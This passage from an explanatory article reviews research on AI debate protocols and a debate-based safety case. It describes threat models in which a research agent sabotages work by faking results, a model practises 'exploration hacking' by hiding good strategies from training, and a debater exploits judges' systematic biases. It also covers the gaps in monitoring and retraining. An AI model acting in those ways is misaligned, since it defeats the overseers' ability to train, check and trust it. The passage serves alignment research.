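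Alice also needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to find one if she has enough independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving base this on John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. Marsh could add a load test, a second calculation by another method and the records of similar bridges. But the judge would have to know that these were independent. If the load test and both calculations relied on the same faulty drawing, they could all be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can reliably tell if evidence is independent.

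The shop owner's question is harder, because one faulty line can spoil a payroll program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a programmer in Alice's position should supply enough tests to make it likely the code works, even if Bob doubts any single test. These tests could give the owner good reason to think the program usually pays people correctly, but they are weaker evidence that it always does.

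Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. They would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Barnes hopes for a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters understand it well enough to quickly find the part containing any mistake. Li and colleagues also ask whether new rules could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their own protocol mostly does not use.

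### What a safety case would still need

Even perfect debate rules would not by themselves show that an AI system is safe to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

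The developer would need to know that training had found the best strategies. A model might avoid trying a good counterargument to keep it hidden from people, and training can't reinforce what the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want guarantees that a model isn't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody knows how to get such guarantees. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking.

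Prover-estimator debate also depends on the quality of the judges' answers. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what would happen if people always found negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could exploit that bias because she writes the sub-claims and picks which to pursue. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. The method also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might give a word different meanings in different sub-claims, as in the argument about primes "between 5 and 10".

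A model's behavior may change after deployment, so Buhl and colleagues would keep holding debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. This helps only where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and 0.5% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. Sabotage that requires 50 bad actions will probably fail, but if one is enough, retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

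### No tests with human judges yet

The papers that introduced these three protocols report no experiments with human judges or debating models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had a computer check their main theorem about varying human judgments, but this shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Guan and Hou made what they describe as the first full attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long stories, with other language models in place of the human judge. The estimator could read the story but often gave probabilities near 50%, and its accuracy stayed around 60% during training. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, didn't clearly do better, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training.

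These results suggest that the protocol may be hard to train, but they are not a fair test of the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas the protocol rewards it for the prover's losses. They also kept the debates short and did not measure obfuscation. They don't regard their results as a refutation, and suggest getting reliable verdicts and coherent sub-claims before testing the protocol on arguments with hidden flaws.
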